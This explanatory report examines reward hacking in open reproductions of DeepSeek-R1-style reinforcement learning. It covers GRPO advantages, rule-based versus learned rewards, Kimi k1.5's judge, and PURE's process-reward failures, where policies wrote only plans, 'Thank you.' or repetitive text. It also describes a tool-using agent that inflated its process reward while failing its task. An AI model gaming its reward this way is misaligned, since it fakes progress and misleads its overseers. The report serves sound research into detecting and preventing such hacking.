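# Reward hacking observed in open reproductions of reasoning-model training

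## What a reasoning-model reproduction trains and rewards

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, often at great length, before it answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model called R1, along with a report on how it had trained the model. DeepSeek mainly used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a scoring rule gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the highly rewarded attempts more likely. Within weeks other groups were publicly repeating the procedure on smaller models, and many published their code, training logs and failures along with their scores.

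These open reproductions are useful for studying reward hacking, which happens when a model gains reward through a flaw in the reward function without doing what the function's designers wanted to reward. But software bugs and quirks of the training mathematics can produce much the same symptoms, so telling the causes apart requires some knowledge of what a run trains and exactly what it rewards.

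### From question to update in R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone. For R1, it added two rounds of fine-tuning on worked examples, mainly to make the output readable and useful outside maths and code. Most of the groups discussed here followed R1-Zero, and "R1-Zero-like training" now means reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model, with no supervised fine-tuning first.

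DeepSeek's base model was DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by Daya Guo, Dejian Yang and colleagues, reports that it was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, the word-pieces that language models process. A base model has only learned to continue text, so it may well follow a question with another question. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* by giving several base models 500 maths questions with no instructions around them, and found that DeepSeek-V3-Base was the least likely to answer.

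A prompt template avoids the problem. DeepSeek put every question into a short template describing a conversation between a user and an assistant, in which the assistant "first thinks about the reasoning process in the mind" and then gives the answer. The template specifies that the reasoning goes between think tags and the answer between answer tags. DeepSeek deliberately left out any request to reflect or double-check, because the researchers wanted to see what the model would do without one.

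A template can change a model's score before training begins. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model from the Qwen family that most reproductions have used, and found that its average score over five maths benchmarks was 38.2% with no template and 0.0% with R1's. A reproduction that trains this model with R1's template therefore starts near zero, and some of its steep early improvement will be the model recovering an ability it already had.

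Training then runs in steps. At each step, the model being trained, called the policy in reinforcement learning, writes several complete responses to each question in a batch. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the journal version that followed in September, that their model wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions, or 512 responses per step, for 10,400 steps. The maximum response length was 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and 65,536 tokens from then on.

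Fixed code scores the responses. A response earns the accuracy reward if a checker, called the verifier, accepts its final answer as correct. For maths problems, the model has to put its answer in a set form, such as inside a box, and the verifier compares it with a reference answer and returns 1 or 0. For programming problems, the verifier runs the submitted code against test cases. A response earns the format reward for putting the reasoning inside the think tags, whatever the tags contain. DeepSeek added the two rewards with equal weight. It used no learned reward model (a neural network trained to score responses) for reasoning tasks because it expected the policy to find ways to hack one.

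Neither reward depends on the quality of the reasoning, so a lucky guess with the required tags gets the same reward as a careful derivation.

To turn rewards into a training signal DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, a method published in 2024. The older standard method, PPO, trains a second network of about the same size as the policy to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network and compares each response with the others sampled for the same question. If the group has G responses with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of response i is

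$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

A response's advantage is how much better or worse it scored than its group. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If two of eight responses to a question are correct, the rewards, ignoring the format reward, are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each correct response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or −0.58. (Code that uses the sample formula for the standard deviation, dividing by seven instead of eight, gets +1.62 and −0.54.) If only one response were correct, its advantage would be +2.65, because a correct response gets a larger advantage when correct responses are rarer in the group. If all eight are right or all eight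 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

Adding back the format reward, worth 1 like the accuracy reward, doesn't change the advantages if all eight responses have their tags in order, because every reward rises by 1 and so does the mean. The format reward therefore stops having any effect once the policy has mastered the tags. But if the question is so hard that none of the eight responses is correct, and four of them have the tags, those four get an advantage of +1 and the others −1. The policy then receives a training signal that looks healthy but has nothing to do with mathematics.

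The full objective that training maximises, for one question, is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big]$$

where ρᵢ is the probability of response i under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. The clip function takes away the incentive to push that ratio far from 1, which keeps one batch from changing the policy too much. The last term, the KL penalty, subtracts an amount that grows as the policy's probabilities drift away from those of a reference model. DeepSeek gave this penalty a small weight, 0.001, and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. Liu and colleagues drop it altogether. Its usual purpose, they argue, is to keep the policy in the region where a learned reward model is still accurate, and a rule-based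 verifier removes that worry. They also print the loss with a division by each response's length, a small-looking term that affects how long responses grow.

During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% according to the original report, and to 77.9% according to the journal version. Its responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. They were also hard to read and sometimes mixed languages.

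### What DeepSeek released, and who tried to repeat it

DeepSeek published its report and the weights of R1-Zero, R1 and six smaller models it had trained on R1's outputs, but not the training code or the dataset. Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) pointed this out in *Logic-RL* when explaining why they had started their own project. They wanted to know whether the same abilities would emerge in much smaller models, and what data that would take. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) write in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, a survey of the replications, that the training configurations were also missing, and that these gaps are why so many groups attempted replications.

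The journal version later supplied many of the settings, but only samples of the data. Some of the published figures are hard to reconcile. Training ran for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, which at the stated 1.6 passes through the data implies a little over 200,000 distinct questions, but the table of reasoning prompts in *DeepSeek-R1* lists fewer than 90,000, even with the bug-fixing problems included. There may be a simple explanation, but outsiders cannot check it without the dataset.

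Reproduction was easier because the method took only a few pages to describe and could be cheap to try. Two weeks after the release, a progress post from Hugging Face's *Open-R1* already listed several small-scale attempts. One of them, TinyZero, trained a model with 3 billion parameters for less than $30.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, started Open-R1 to rebuild the missing training pipeline and data. The plan in its code repository, *Open R1*, was to imitate R1's outputs first, then repeat the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, and finally combine the two. The first step was complete in late May 2025.

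The other projects are narrower. For Logic-RL, Xie and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on fewer than 5,000 computer-generated puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran one simple recipe on ten base models from several families. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, with no format reward. Liu and colleagues corrected the GRPO algorithm and used their version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), to train a 7-billion-parameter model in 27 hours on eight graphics processors.

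DAPO, from ByteDance, used a modified GRPO to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model on 17,000 maths problems, rewritten so that every answer is an integer. Open-Reasoner-Zero, from StepFun, trained the same base model on 129,000 problems, but used PPO and rewarded only accuracy. PURE went against DeepSeek's advice by using a learned process reward model, which scores each step of a response.

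Some of these are reproductions only in a loose sense. Several changed the algorithm, others left out the format reward, and the final Logic-RL model started from an instruction-tuned model rather than a base model because Xie and colleagues found that it did slightly better on their tests. This variety is mostly an advantage for studying reward hacking, since it lets us compare runs that rewarded different things. The heavy reliance on Qwen is a bigger limitation. Zeng and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 base models already follow instructions and check their own work before any reinforcement learning, so what a Qwen policy does under a given reward may not carry over to other models.

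### Four explanations for the same curve

Training runs are usually shown as curves of average reward and average response length at each step. A rise in both does not necessarily mean that the model is learning to think harder. In one SimpleRL-Zoo run, the average benchmark score of Mistral-7B-v0.1 rose from 5.3% to 18.6% and its responses got longer. But Zeng and colleagues also tracked the clipped ratio, the share of responses that hit the token limit (unrelated to the clip function in the loss). The ratio was high for this model, while for most models it stayed below 5%. When the researchers read this model's responses, they found "incoherent, mixed-language gibberish".

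When a model behaves strangely while its training curve rises, there are at least four possible causes, and public reports often describe all of them as reward hacking. The following sections assign each finding to one of the four. The examples in this section are invented.

In true reward hacking, the policy gets reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward function. For example, if a verifier accepts any response with the correct number somewhere between the answer tags, the policy can learn to list every whole number from 0 to 100. Its reward then rises sharply even though it does no arithmetic.

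A loss artifact comes from the way the loss is computed, and would appear even with a flawless reward. Suppose the loss averages over the lines of a response, so each line of a forty-line wrong answer is penalized a fortieth as much as a one-line wrong answer. Wrong answers will gradually break up into many short lines, even though this doesn't increase the policy's reward.

Some behaviours change during training because the reward function neither rewards nor penalises them. For example, a policy rewarded only for its final number might stop using punctuation in its working over thousands of training steps. This is an unrewarded side effect, because the policy gets no extra reward for leaving punctuation out.

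The reward code can also contain bugs. For example, code meant to compare decimals might drop everything after the decimal point, so that 3.2 counts as equal to 3.9. The reward is then too high from the first step, before the policy has learned anything, and the fault is entirely in the measurement.

A bug can lead to reward hacking partway through a run. If the policy in the last example later stops giving decimals because whole numbers get the same reward, it has begun to exploit the bug. The case becomes reward hacking when the policy's behaviour changes in a way that collects the undeserved reward, whether the flaw was a designer's oversight or a programmer's mistake.

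In principle, each explanation has its own test. If a behaviour is a hack, the reward gain should mostly vanish on held-out problems, preferably scored by a verifier that training did not use. If it is a loss artifact, changing the loss but not the rewards should remove it. If it is an unrewarded side effect, a small reward or penalty aimed at it should be enough to shift it. Bugs are the easiest to confirm, by rescoring the saved responses with corrected code. All of these tests need more than a reward curve, such as the responses themselves, the reward code, or the ability to rerun training.

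## Choosing the reward: why DeepSeek used rules for reasoning

DeepSeek chose fixed code, rather than a learned reward model, to score R1-Zero's responses, and most of the open reproductions did the same. Fixed code can score only what a programmer is able to specify, such as whether two numbers are equal. Essays and other responses that can't be checked this way can be scored by a learned reward model, but its reliability is limited by its training. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward methods, attributes the prominence of rule-based rewards to R1's success.

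DeepSeek's argument for the choice was short, though, and the evidence it eventually published comes from a different kind of task.

### DeepSeek's reasons, in two versions

DeepSeek wrote in the January 2025 version of *DeepSeek-R1* that it had avoided learned reward models for R1-Zero because they "may suffer from reward hacking" in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them takes extra resources and complicates the pipeline.

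The second reason, the work of retraining a reward model, follows from the first. Researchers train a reward model on a fixed collection of scored responses, and it is most reliable on similar responses. Reinforcement learning then moves the policy towards responses the reward model scores highly, including those it overrates. To correct the reward model, researchers have to collect responses from the changed policy, get better scores for them, retrain the reward model and resume reinforcement learning, possibly many times. If they notice a flaw in a rule-based reward, they only need to edit its code.

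Small error rates matter when training is this large. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million responses during training, so a reward model that wrongly accepted one in a thousand would give out roughly 5,000 undeserved rewards. GRPO can weight these rewards heavily. If all sixteen responses to a hard question are wrong and the reward model accepts one of them, that response gets an advantage of +3.87, while a correct response to a question that the policy gets right half the time gets only +1. Training then makes the mistaken response more likely, so the error becomes more common.

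A rule-based verifier with the same error rate would do just as much harm. The case for rules must be that they make fewer exploitable errors and that people can find those errors by reading the code. DeepSeek took this view a month before R1 in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which called rule-based checking "resistant to manipulation or exploitation".

The cost argument is harder to assess because *DeepSeek-R1* gives no price for retraining a reward model. The paper does put the R1-Zero run at 101,000 GPU hours, or $202,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek's rule-based checks need no GPU memory, but they are slow enough that the engineers scheduled them to run alongside other parts of the pipeline.

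DeepSeek objected much more firmly to process reward models, which score each step of a response. The January report lists them among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. First, a step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, judging whether an intermediate step is correct is hard, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling does not scale. Third, a process reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", which brings back the retraining problem. DeepSeek cites a 2022 paper by Gao and colleagues for this last claim but shows no run of its own. It did find process models useful for picking the best of several finished responses and for guiding a search, but judged the benefit too small to justify the extra computation during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also warned readers not to conclude from its failures that the approach can't work.

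In the January report, DeepSeek says that learned reward models in general may be hacked and that process reward models certainly will be, but it gives no example of either. In the later version, which matches the September 2025 journal article, DeepSeek rules out both outcome and process reward models for reasoning tasks, citing its "observation" that such models are susceptible to hacking. The passage on process reward models is essentially unchanged.

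The new wording is a stronger claim because other researchers can ask to see an observation. The January sentence began with "we find that", though, so DeepSeek may already have had particular runs in mind. The later version gives an example involving a reward model for helpfulness, which DeepSeek used in training R1.

### The learned rewards in R1's own training

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with only rule-based rewards. It used other rewards too for R1, because it wanted that model to write, translate and chat as well as solve problems, and fixed code can't score something like a short story.

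The company had faced the same problem with DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model built on the same base. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, it used rules wherever they could check the answer. For questions with a free-form reference answer, a learned reward model decided whether the response matched. For creative writing and other tasks with no reference answer, it scored the response directly. DeepSeek trained the reward model on examples that included the reasoning behind each score, which it said helped reduce the risk of reward hacking.

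For R1, DeepSeek used model-based matching to filter data but kept it out of the reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Between R1's two rounds of reinforcement learning, the team sampled many responses and kept about 600,000 correct ones as fine-tuning examples. For some questions, DeepSeek-V3 judged correctness, given both the response and the reference answer. A fallible judge is much safer in this role because each mistake adds one bad example to a large dataset, whereas in reinforcement learning the policy would keep adapting to the judge's mistakes for thousands of steps.

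DeepSeek added the helpfulness reward model in the second round. To build it, DeepSeek collected pairs of responses to general questions, covering creative writing, editing, factual questions and role-play, and had DeepSeek-V3 compare each pair four times. DeepSeek instructed the judge to write its own answer first, then consider whether each response was helpful, relevant and concise, and then choose one of five verdicts, from "A is significantly better" to "B is significantly better". DeepSeek averaged the four judgments and kept the lengths of preferred and rejected responses similar across the dataset, so that the reward model would not just learn to prefer longer responses. The final training set had 66,000 pairs.

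During reinforcement learning, this model scored only the final summary that R1 writes after its reasoning, because DeepSeek wanted to interfere with the reasoning as little as possible. A separate reward model for safety scored the entire response, including the reasoning, since harmful content could appear anywhere in it.

These precautions are sensible, but they cover only some of the possible biases. Matching lengths does not prevent a preference for confident phrasing or heavy use of bullet points, for example. The source of the training data also limits how good the scores could be. DeepSeek describes hacked responses as ones that "diverge from authentic human preferences", but the preferences in the training data came from DeepSeek-V3, so even a helpfulness model that learned them perfectly would reproduce the judgments of another language model.

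As a last precaution, DeepSeek limited how long it trained the model with preference rewards. The second round of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps, and general questions and their preference rewards were included only in the final 400. The later version of *DeepSeek-R1* explains that more steps with this kind of reward may lead to reward hacking, citing a plot in the supplement.

### The one published hacking curve

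In a plot by Guo and colleagues, the score from the helpfulness reward model trends upwards during training while performance on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, declines. They call this reward hacking in the caption.

The axes show roughly how large the effect is. Training runs to about 700 steps. The reward scale is marked from 3.00 to 5.00, and the Codeforces scale, which shows the share of problems solved on a single attempt, from 0.28 to 0.36. The decline in programming performance therefore can't be much more than eight percentage points, and the rise in reward can't be much more than two points. A scale this narrow makes a modest decline look steep. The accompanying paragraph does not name the model, list the other active rewards, or report a comparison run without the helpfulness reward.

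That comparison matters because the plot has more than one possible explanation. Writing responses people like, which the helpfulness reward was supposed to measure, is a different skill from solving contest problems. If the run trained on essays and role-play, the policy might have lost some programming ability even under a perfect measure of helpfulness, and the decline would then be an unrewarded side effect.

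A second measure of helpfulness would help to show hacking. If the reward model's score rose while human readers liked the responses less, the policy would clearly be exploiting a flaw. DeepSeek published no such comparison for the 700 steps. It did test the finished R1 on two benchmarks of general helpfulness, with OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, and R1 did well, scoring 87.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 92.3% on ArenaHard. But that model had only 400 steps of preference rewards, so its scores don't show what happens in a longer run. ArenaHard is also a weaker check because its instructions to the judge, as *DeepSeek-R1* prints them, are word for word the ones DeepSeek used to label its preference pairs. A response style that exploits those instructions might therefore score well with both judges.

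DeepSeek may still have interpreted its own run correctly. Its researchers could read the responses and may well have seen the policy exploiting the reward model. It's also quite plausible that a policy trained to write pleasing summaries would reason less carefully. But the plot alone shows only that optimising the helpfulness score for several hundred steps coincided with worse programming.

The plot is even weaker evidence about mathematics, because DeepSeek published no run in which a policy hacked a learned outcome model that scored answers to maths problems. Scoring those answers can also be much easier than scoring helpfulness. The helpfulness model has to predict a preference with nothing to check the response against, whereas a maths reward model can be given the reference answer and then only has to decide whether two expressions are equivalent.

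DeepSeek seems to accept this distinction. The later version of *DeepSeek-R1* includes a list of findings meant to help others reproduce the work, which says that rules and language models that compare an answer with a known correct one have both held up well against hacking. DeepSeek adds that the language models work best when the answer is a phrase or a single sentence, and that this approach carries over poorly to long-form writing. In its discussion of limitations, DeepSeek says that a reward from a model becomes easier to exploit as training progresses, and that scaling up pure reinforcement learning on tasks without a reliable reward remains an open problem.

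This is much narrower than the lesson many readers took from R1. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), for instance, attributes the hacking in earlier reinforcement learning to inaccurate reward models, without distinguishing those that see a reference answer from those that don't. In DeepSeek's fuller account, whether the checker sees a reference answer matters more than whether it is a neural network. That leaves open why DeepSeek used only rules for R1-Zero if a language model with the reference answer is also robust. The main reason may be simplicity, since a rule takes little compute and is nearly always right when the model must put a number in a box.

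### Kimi k1.5 and its learned judge for mathematics

Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, is a large-scale counterexample. Moonshot released it on the same day as R1, according to Interconnects' *Recent reasoning research*. It attracted far less attention, partly because Moonshot did not release the weights. *Kimi k1.5* (2025) describes a system that, like DeepSeek's, rewards correct final answers and avoids process reward models. For mathematics, however, the system uses a learned model to check whether answers are correct.

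The Kimi team trained two reward models because one answer can take many forms. A verifier that compares text will reject (a + 2)(a − 2) when the reference answer is a² − 4, although the two are equal. Algebra software can handle this example, but there are always other forms that nobody has programmed it to handle. Both reward models took the question, the reference answer and the response as input.

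The first reward model was a conventional one, fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, that output a single number. The second was trained on a similar number of examples that included written reasoning, and it worked through each comparison before giving a verdict. In manual spot checks, the first was right about 84.4% of the time and the second 98.5%. The team used the second for training.

The 84.4% accuracy supports DeepSeek's distrust of conventional reward models, because the model misjudged roughly one response in six even with the correct answer supplied. To estimate how this could affect a training run, suppose the conventional model accepts 15.6% of wrong answers and the reasoning model 1.5%, and that the mistakes are random. For a hard question with sixteen wrong responses, the conventional model would accept at least one about 93% of the time, and the reasoning model about 21%.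 The published accuracies do not separate wrong acceptances from wrong rejections, so the real rates of wrong acceptance could be higher or lower.

Random grading mistakes would mostly add noise, since no particular habit would earn the undeserved rewards. Hacking requires mistakes with a pattern, such as a judge's tendency to accept wrong answers that come with a confident derivation. A spot check can easily miss such a pattern if the policy hasn't started producing those responses yet. The Kimi team does not say how many responses it checked or what point in training they came from.

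Still, Kimi k1.5, trained with a learned judge, scored 77.5% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination and 96.2% on MATH-500, another set of competition problems. R1 scored 79.8% and 97.3%. The two models differ in too many ways to attribute the small gap to the reward, but the results suggest that large-scale training on mathematics can work with a learned judge.

The Kimi team was at least as worried about lucky guesses, which earn full reward even from a perfect verifier, so it removed multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions from its training data. For general question-answering, it asked a model to guess the answer without any reasoning and dropped the question if any of eight guesses was correct. The team says this removed most of the easy-to-hack questions.

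DeepSeek's data would have done poorly under this filter because it included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options each. A blind guess is right 25% of the time with four options and 12.5% with eight, so eight independent guesses would include the correct option about 90% and 66% of the time. Even a rule that compares option letters without error will often reward lucky guesses. DeepSeek did exclude mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. Interconnects reports that Open-Reasoner-Zero, the StepFun project, left out both proofs and multiple-choice problems because its rule-based reward could not evaluate them well.

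For programming, the Kimi team used tests, as DeepSeek did, but many problems from the web come without any. The team had its model write programs to generate the missing tests. For each problem, the team produced 50 test cases and ran ten solutions known to be correct on each. A test case counted as valid if at least seven of the ten solutions gave the same result, and the problem entered the training set if at least nine of the ten passed all its valid tests. Of 1,000 contest problems sampled, 323 were kept. A rule-based reward can therefore depend on a language model's earlier work. If the generated tests miss an important case, the policy can earn full reward with a program that fails on it.

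The team also added a reward for brevity. Among the responses to one question, this reward falls steadily from +0.5 for a correct response that is the shortest in the group to −0.5 for one that is the longest. Wrong responses follow the same scale but never get more than zero. The team found that this reward slowed early training, so they switched it on only after an initial phase.

Kimi's judge is what this report calls a model-based verifier. It checks responses against a reference answer, so its success is weak evidence about learned rewards that have none. Outsiders also cannot examine Kimi's model for signs of hacking, because its weights and training responses are private. Better evidence on how well such judges resist hacking has to come from open projects that used them anyway.

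### What later developers chose

For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), released that December, DeepSeek still scored reasoning tasks with rule-based outcome rewards, a length penalty and a reward for keeping to one language. It scored agent tasks, in which the model uses tools over many steps, the same way. For general tasks, it used a generative reward model, a language model that writes out its assessment, with separate criteria for each prompt.

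DeepSeek trained R1 in stages and used preference rewards only in the last 400 steps. For V3.2, it merged reasoning, agent tasks and general alignment into a single stage of reinforcement learning, partly to stop the model from forgetting one skill while it learned another. If the general tasks were included from the start, V3.2 had much longer than R1 to learn to exploit flaws in the learned reward. Specific criteria for each prompt may make those flaws harder to exploit, and continued training on reasoning tasks should at least limit the kind of decline that appeared in the Codeforces plot.

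DeepSeek also widened the range of tasks that rules can score. *Read on DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a set of technical notes on the release, describes more than 1,800 synthetic environments with 85,000 prompts. For programming, DeepSeek turned real bug reports and their fixes into environments with runnable tests. For everyday tasks such as planning a trip under constraints, an automated system generated each task together with a program to check the result, aiming for tasks that are hard to solve but easy to verify. This suggests a different response to R1's limitation, which is to design tasks around a verifier that developers can trust. DeepSeek still used a learned model, a generative reward model, to filter the question-and-answer pairs for training search agents.

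Rules are hard to apply to some tasks. A long research report has no single correct answer, and two good reports on the same question may have almost no sentences in common. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains models to write such reports, gives each question its own rubric, a weighted list of criteria, and has a language model judge the response against it. The argument for rubrics is that concrete criteria leave less room for the judge's biases than a general request to rate quality. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) also uses rubrics, with standard GRPO. A language model gives the report 0 to 4 points on each criterion, and the main reward is the average, weighted by importance. Smaller rewards cover format, citations and tool use.

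Suppose a rubric has three criteria with weights of 3, 2 and 1, and a report scores 4, 2 and 0 out of 4 on them. Its reward is (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / 6, or 0.67. The policy can gain another 0.17 by fully meeting either the second criterion or the third, least important one. It will tend to improve wherever the judge is easiest to satisfy, and if a sentence that merely echoes a criterion earns the points, training will tend to reinforce such sentences. A rubric makes the reward more specific, but the judge still has to distinguish reports that meet the criteria from reports that only appear to.

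## Using a learned judge anyway: what open projects observed

Several open projects used the learned rewards that DeepSeek had avoided. Some used process reward models, and others used model-based verifiers like Kimi's. Their records show when and how some of these rewards failed.

DeepSeek had found process models useful for picking the best of several finished responses, but not for training. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in the wider literature. Step scores often help with selection and search, but in reinforcement learning their advantage is less clear and the hacking can be severe.

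### Summing the steps or taking the worst one

A project called PURE, which appeared in April 2025, offered an explanation for the split. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, point out that the two uses combine the step scores differently. When researchers use a process model to choose between finished responses, they usually rate each response by its lowest-scoring step, since one bad step can ruin a derivation. Reinforcement learning normally adds the scores up. It credits step t with its own reward and all the later ones:

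$$Q_t = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i \ge t} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, r_i\Big]$$

Here rᵢ is the reward for step i, and γ is a discount factor that can make distant rewards count for less. PURE replaces the sum with a minimum. If w is the worst of the n steps, the credit for step t is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

Every step up to and including the worst one therefore gets the worst step's reward, and later steps get nothing. To avoid rewriting the training code, Cheng and colleagues keep the sum but first rescale each reward:

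$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

The fraction gives low-scoring steps more weight. As the temperature T approaches zero, all the weight goes to the lowest-scoring step, and the sum becomes that step's score. PURE trains with T = 0.1.

Cheng and colleagues illustrate the difference with a failed nine-step response from training. The first three steps plan the solution and the other six carry it out, with four mistakes. The published credits imply the step rewards below. The last column uses T = 1, which gives a softened version of the minimum.

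| Step | Reward | Credit, sum | Credit, softened minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plan) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (plan) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (plan) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 (solution) | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 (solution, wrong) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 (solution) | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 (solution, wrong) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 (solution, wrong) | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
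| 9 (solution, wrong) | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

Under the sum, the planning steps get large positive credit even though the response fails. Step 4 is correct and has a reward of 0.90, but it gets negative credit because of the mistakes that follow it. Training on this response therefore makes planning more likely and solving less likely. If the response had stopped after the plan, its total reward would have been 2.71, slightly more than the 2.54 for the whole attempt.

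The softened minimum lowers the probability of all nine steps, especially the first wrong one. A rule-based accuracy reward would also have penalised the whole response, but without singling out the mistake.

Taking the minimum still leaves an incentive to stop early. The plan alone has a minimum of 0.75 and the full attempt has −0.70, so a policy that happened to write only a plan would score higher. But failed attempts no longer push the policy toward stopping early, and adding more easy steps can't raise the total. This should delay hacking, and hacking did come later in PURE's runs.

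### PURE's three hacks

Cheng and colleagues trained their process model on PRM800K, a dataset in which people marked individual steps of maths solutions as right or wrong. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution, it beat the benchmark's best reported result. They then used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 problems, with 512 responses per training step.

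With summed rewards, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80 the model's average score on five maths benchmarks was around 30%, compared with 39.5% before any training. Adding a rule-based accuracy reward on a tenth of the problems didn't prevent the collapse. With the minimum instead of the sum, training was stable for more than 200 steps, and the best checkpoint averaged 49.3%. At step 270, however, the process reward went up while the accuracy reward, which the researchers logged but did not train on, fell sharply. The same thing eventually happened in every run that used process rewards alone. The logged accuracy reward makes this much clearer evidence of hacking than DeepSeek's plot, which compared a helpfulness score with an unrelated programming test.

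Training with summed rewards collapsed because the model produced responses that planned and never solved anything, as expected from the worked example. The plans were sound, and the process model scored them correctly. Summing the scores caused the problem, and using the minimum instead fixed it.

In another case, the policy learned to put its whole response into a single step, which left the process model with nothing to compare. This happened when the researchers compared each step's reward with the average step reward in the other responses to the same question. If that average is 0.1, a one-step response has 0.1 subtracted from its credit, while the opening of a six-step response has 0.6 subtracted, even if both responses earned the same total. The researchers removed the bias by spreading the comparison over tokens and dividing by the maximum response length. Cheng and colleagues list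 this as reward hacking, but by the definitions used here it is a loss artifact, because the advantage formula favoured fewer steps even when the rewards were equal.

At step 270, the policy turned to a different hack. It stopped attempting the problem and wrote "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday.", or nothing. A process model of this kind reads from left to right and scores each step without access to later ones. "Thank you." contains no mathematical error, so it gets a high score even though no solution follows. This is reward hacking in the strict sense. Cheng and colleagues see no way to fix this within the current design of these models. They suggest trying process models that write out an assessment, but the fix they tested was to bring back some rule-based rewards.

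They kept the process reward for every problem and added a reference answer and an accuracy reward for a tenth of them, about 800. Training was about as stable as with accuracy rewards alone. The best checkpoint scored 82.5% on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, and averaged 53.3% over the five benchmarks. The same model trained only on accuracy rewards, with reference answers for every problem, averaged 48.3%.

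Most of that five-point gap comes from AMC23, where the scores were 82.5% and 60.0%, a difference of nine problems. On the other four benchmarks the averages are 46.0% and 45.3%. The evidence for the mixture is stronger on the two other base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, where it led by about three points on average and on more than one benchmark. So a small number of reference answers was enough to keep the process model useful, though the headline score exaggerates the benefit.

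The mixture still failed in a separate run on Qwen2.5-7B, in which Cheng and colleagues doubled the process reward. Up to step 360, wrong responses were longer and more repetitive than right ones, and the rule-based verifier accepted no responses that were highly repetitive or hit the token limit. It accepted a few at step 361, and by step 365 reward and accuracy had both dropped sharply. The collapse took five gradient updates, one per step, and about 2,500 responses.

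Cheng and colleagues blame repetitive responses that had correct answers. The verifier checked only the answer, and the process model's training data contained no endless repetition, so neither reward discouraged it. The evidence is mostly the timing. Giving such responses a reward of zero instead of one helped little, because the policy moved to kinds of repetition that their detector missed. That could happen even if repetition itself did not increase the reward, since training could then reinforce only the kinds that went undetected.

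### When the process reward outweighs the answer

Other projects had the same problem of balance. *CAPO* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, August 2025) replaced the specialised process model with an ordinary language model that reads a whole response and lists the wrong steps. Tokens in those steps lose some reward, and a rule-based verifier still rewards the final answer. When the penalty was too large, the policy learned to write long sequences of simple, correct steps, so responses got longer and the reward per token rose while accuracy fell. *CAPO* fixed this by weighting the answer twice as heavily as the penalty, so that a response with the right answer always outranks one with a wrong answer.

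*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (Zhao, Cao and Hu, October 2026) followed this kind of trade-off over a whole run, on a very different task. The study trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to edit film trailers, using tools over dozens of turns. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored each turn to give a process reward, and the finished edit got a separate outcome reward from fixed rules, a different Gemini model or both. The policy's advantage was the outcome advantage plus half the process advantage.

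After update 30 of 50, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The final model made 166 tool calls per task, compared with 52 for a model trained on outcomes alone. It inspected more footage, reasoned longer and corrected itself more often. The judge had rewarded all of these behaviors, but the model often failed to deliver an edit. In validation, 44.1% of its attempts ran out of budget, compared with 0.3% for the outcome-only model. Its overall score was 0.334, compared with 0.413 for the outcome-only model.

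GRPO's reward normalisation may have made this worse. If every attempt at a task runs out of budget and gets the same outcome score, the process reward is the only signal left, as the format reward is on maths problems the policy never solves.

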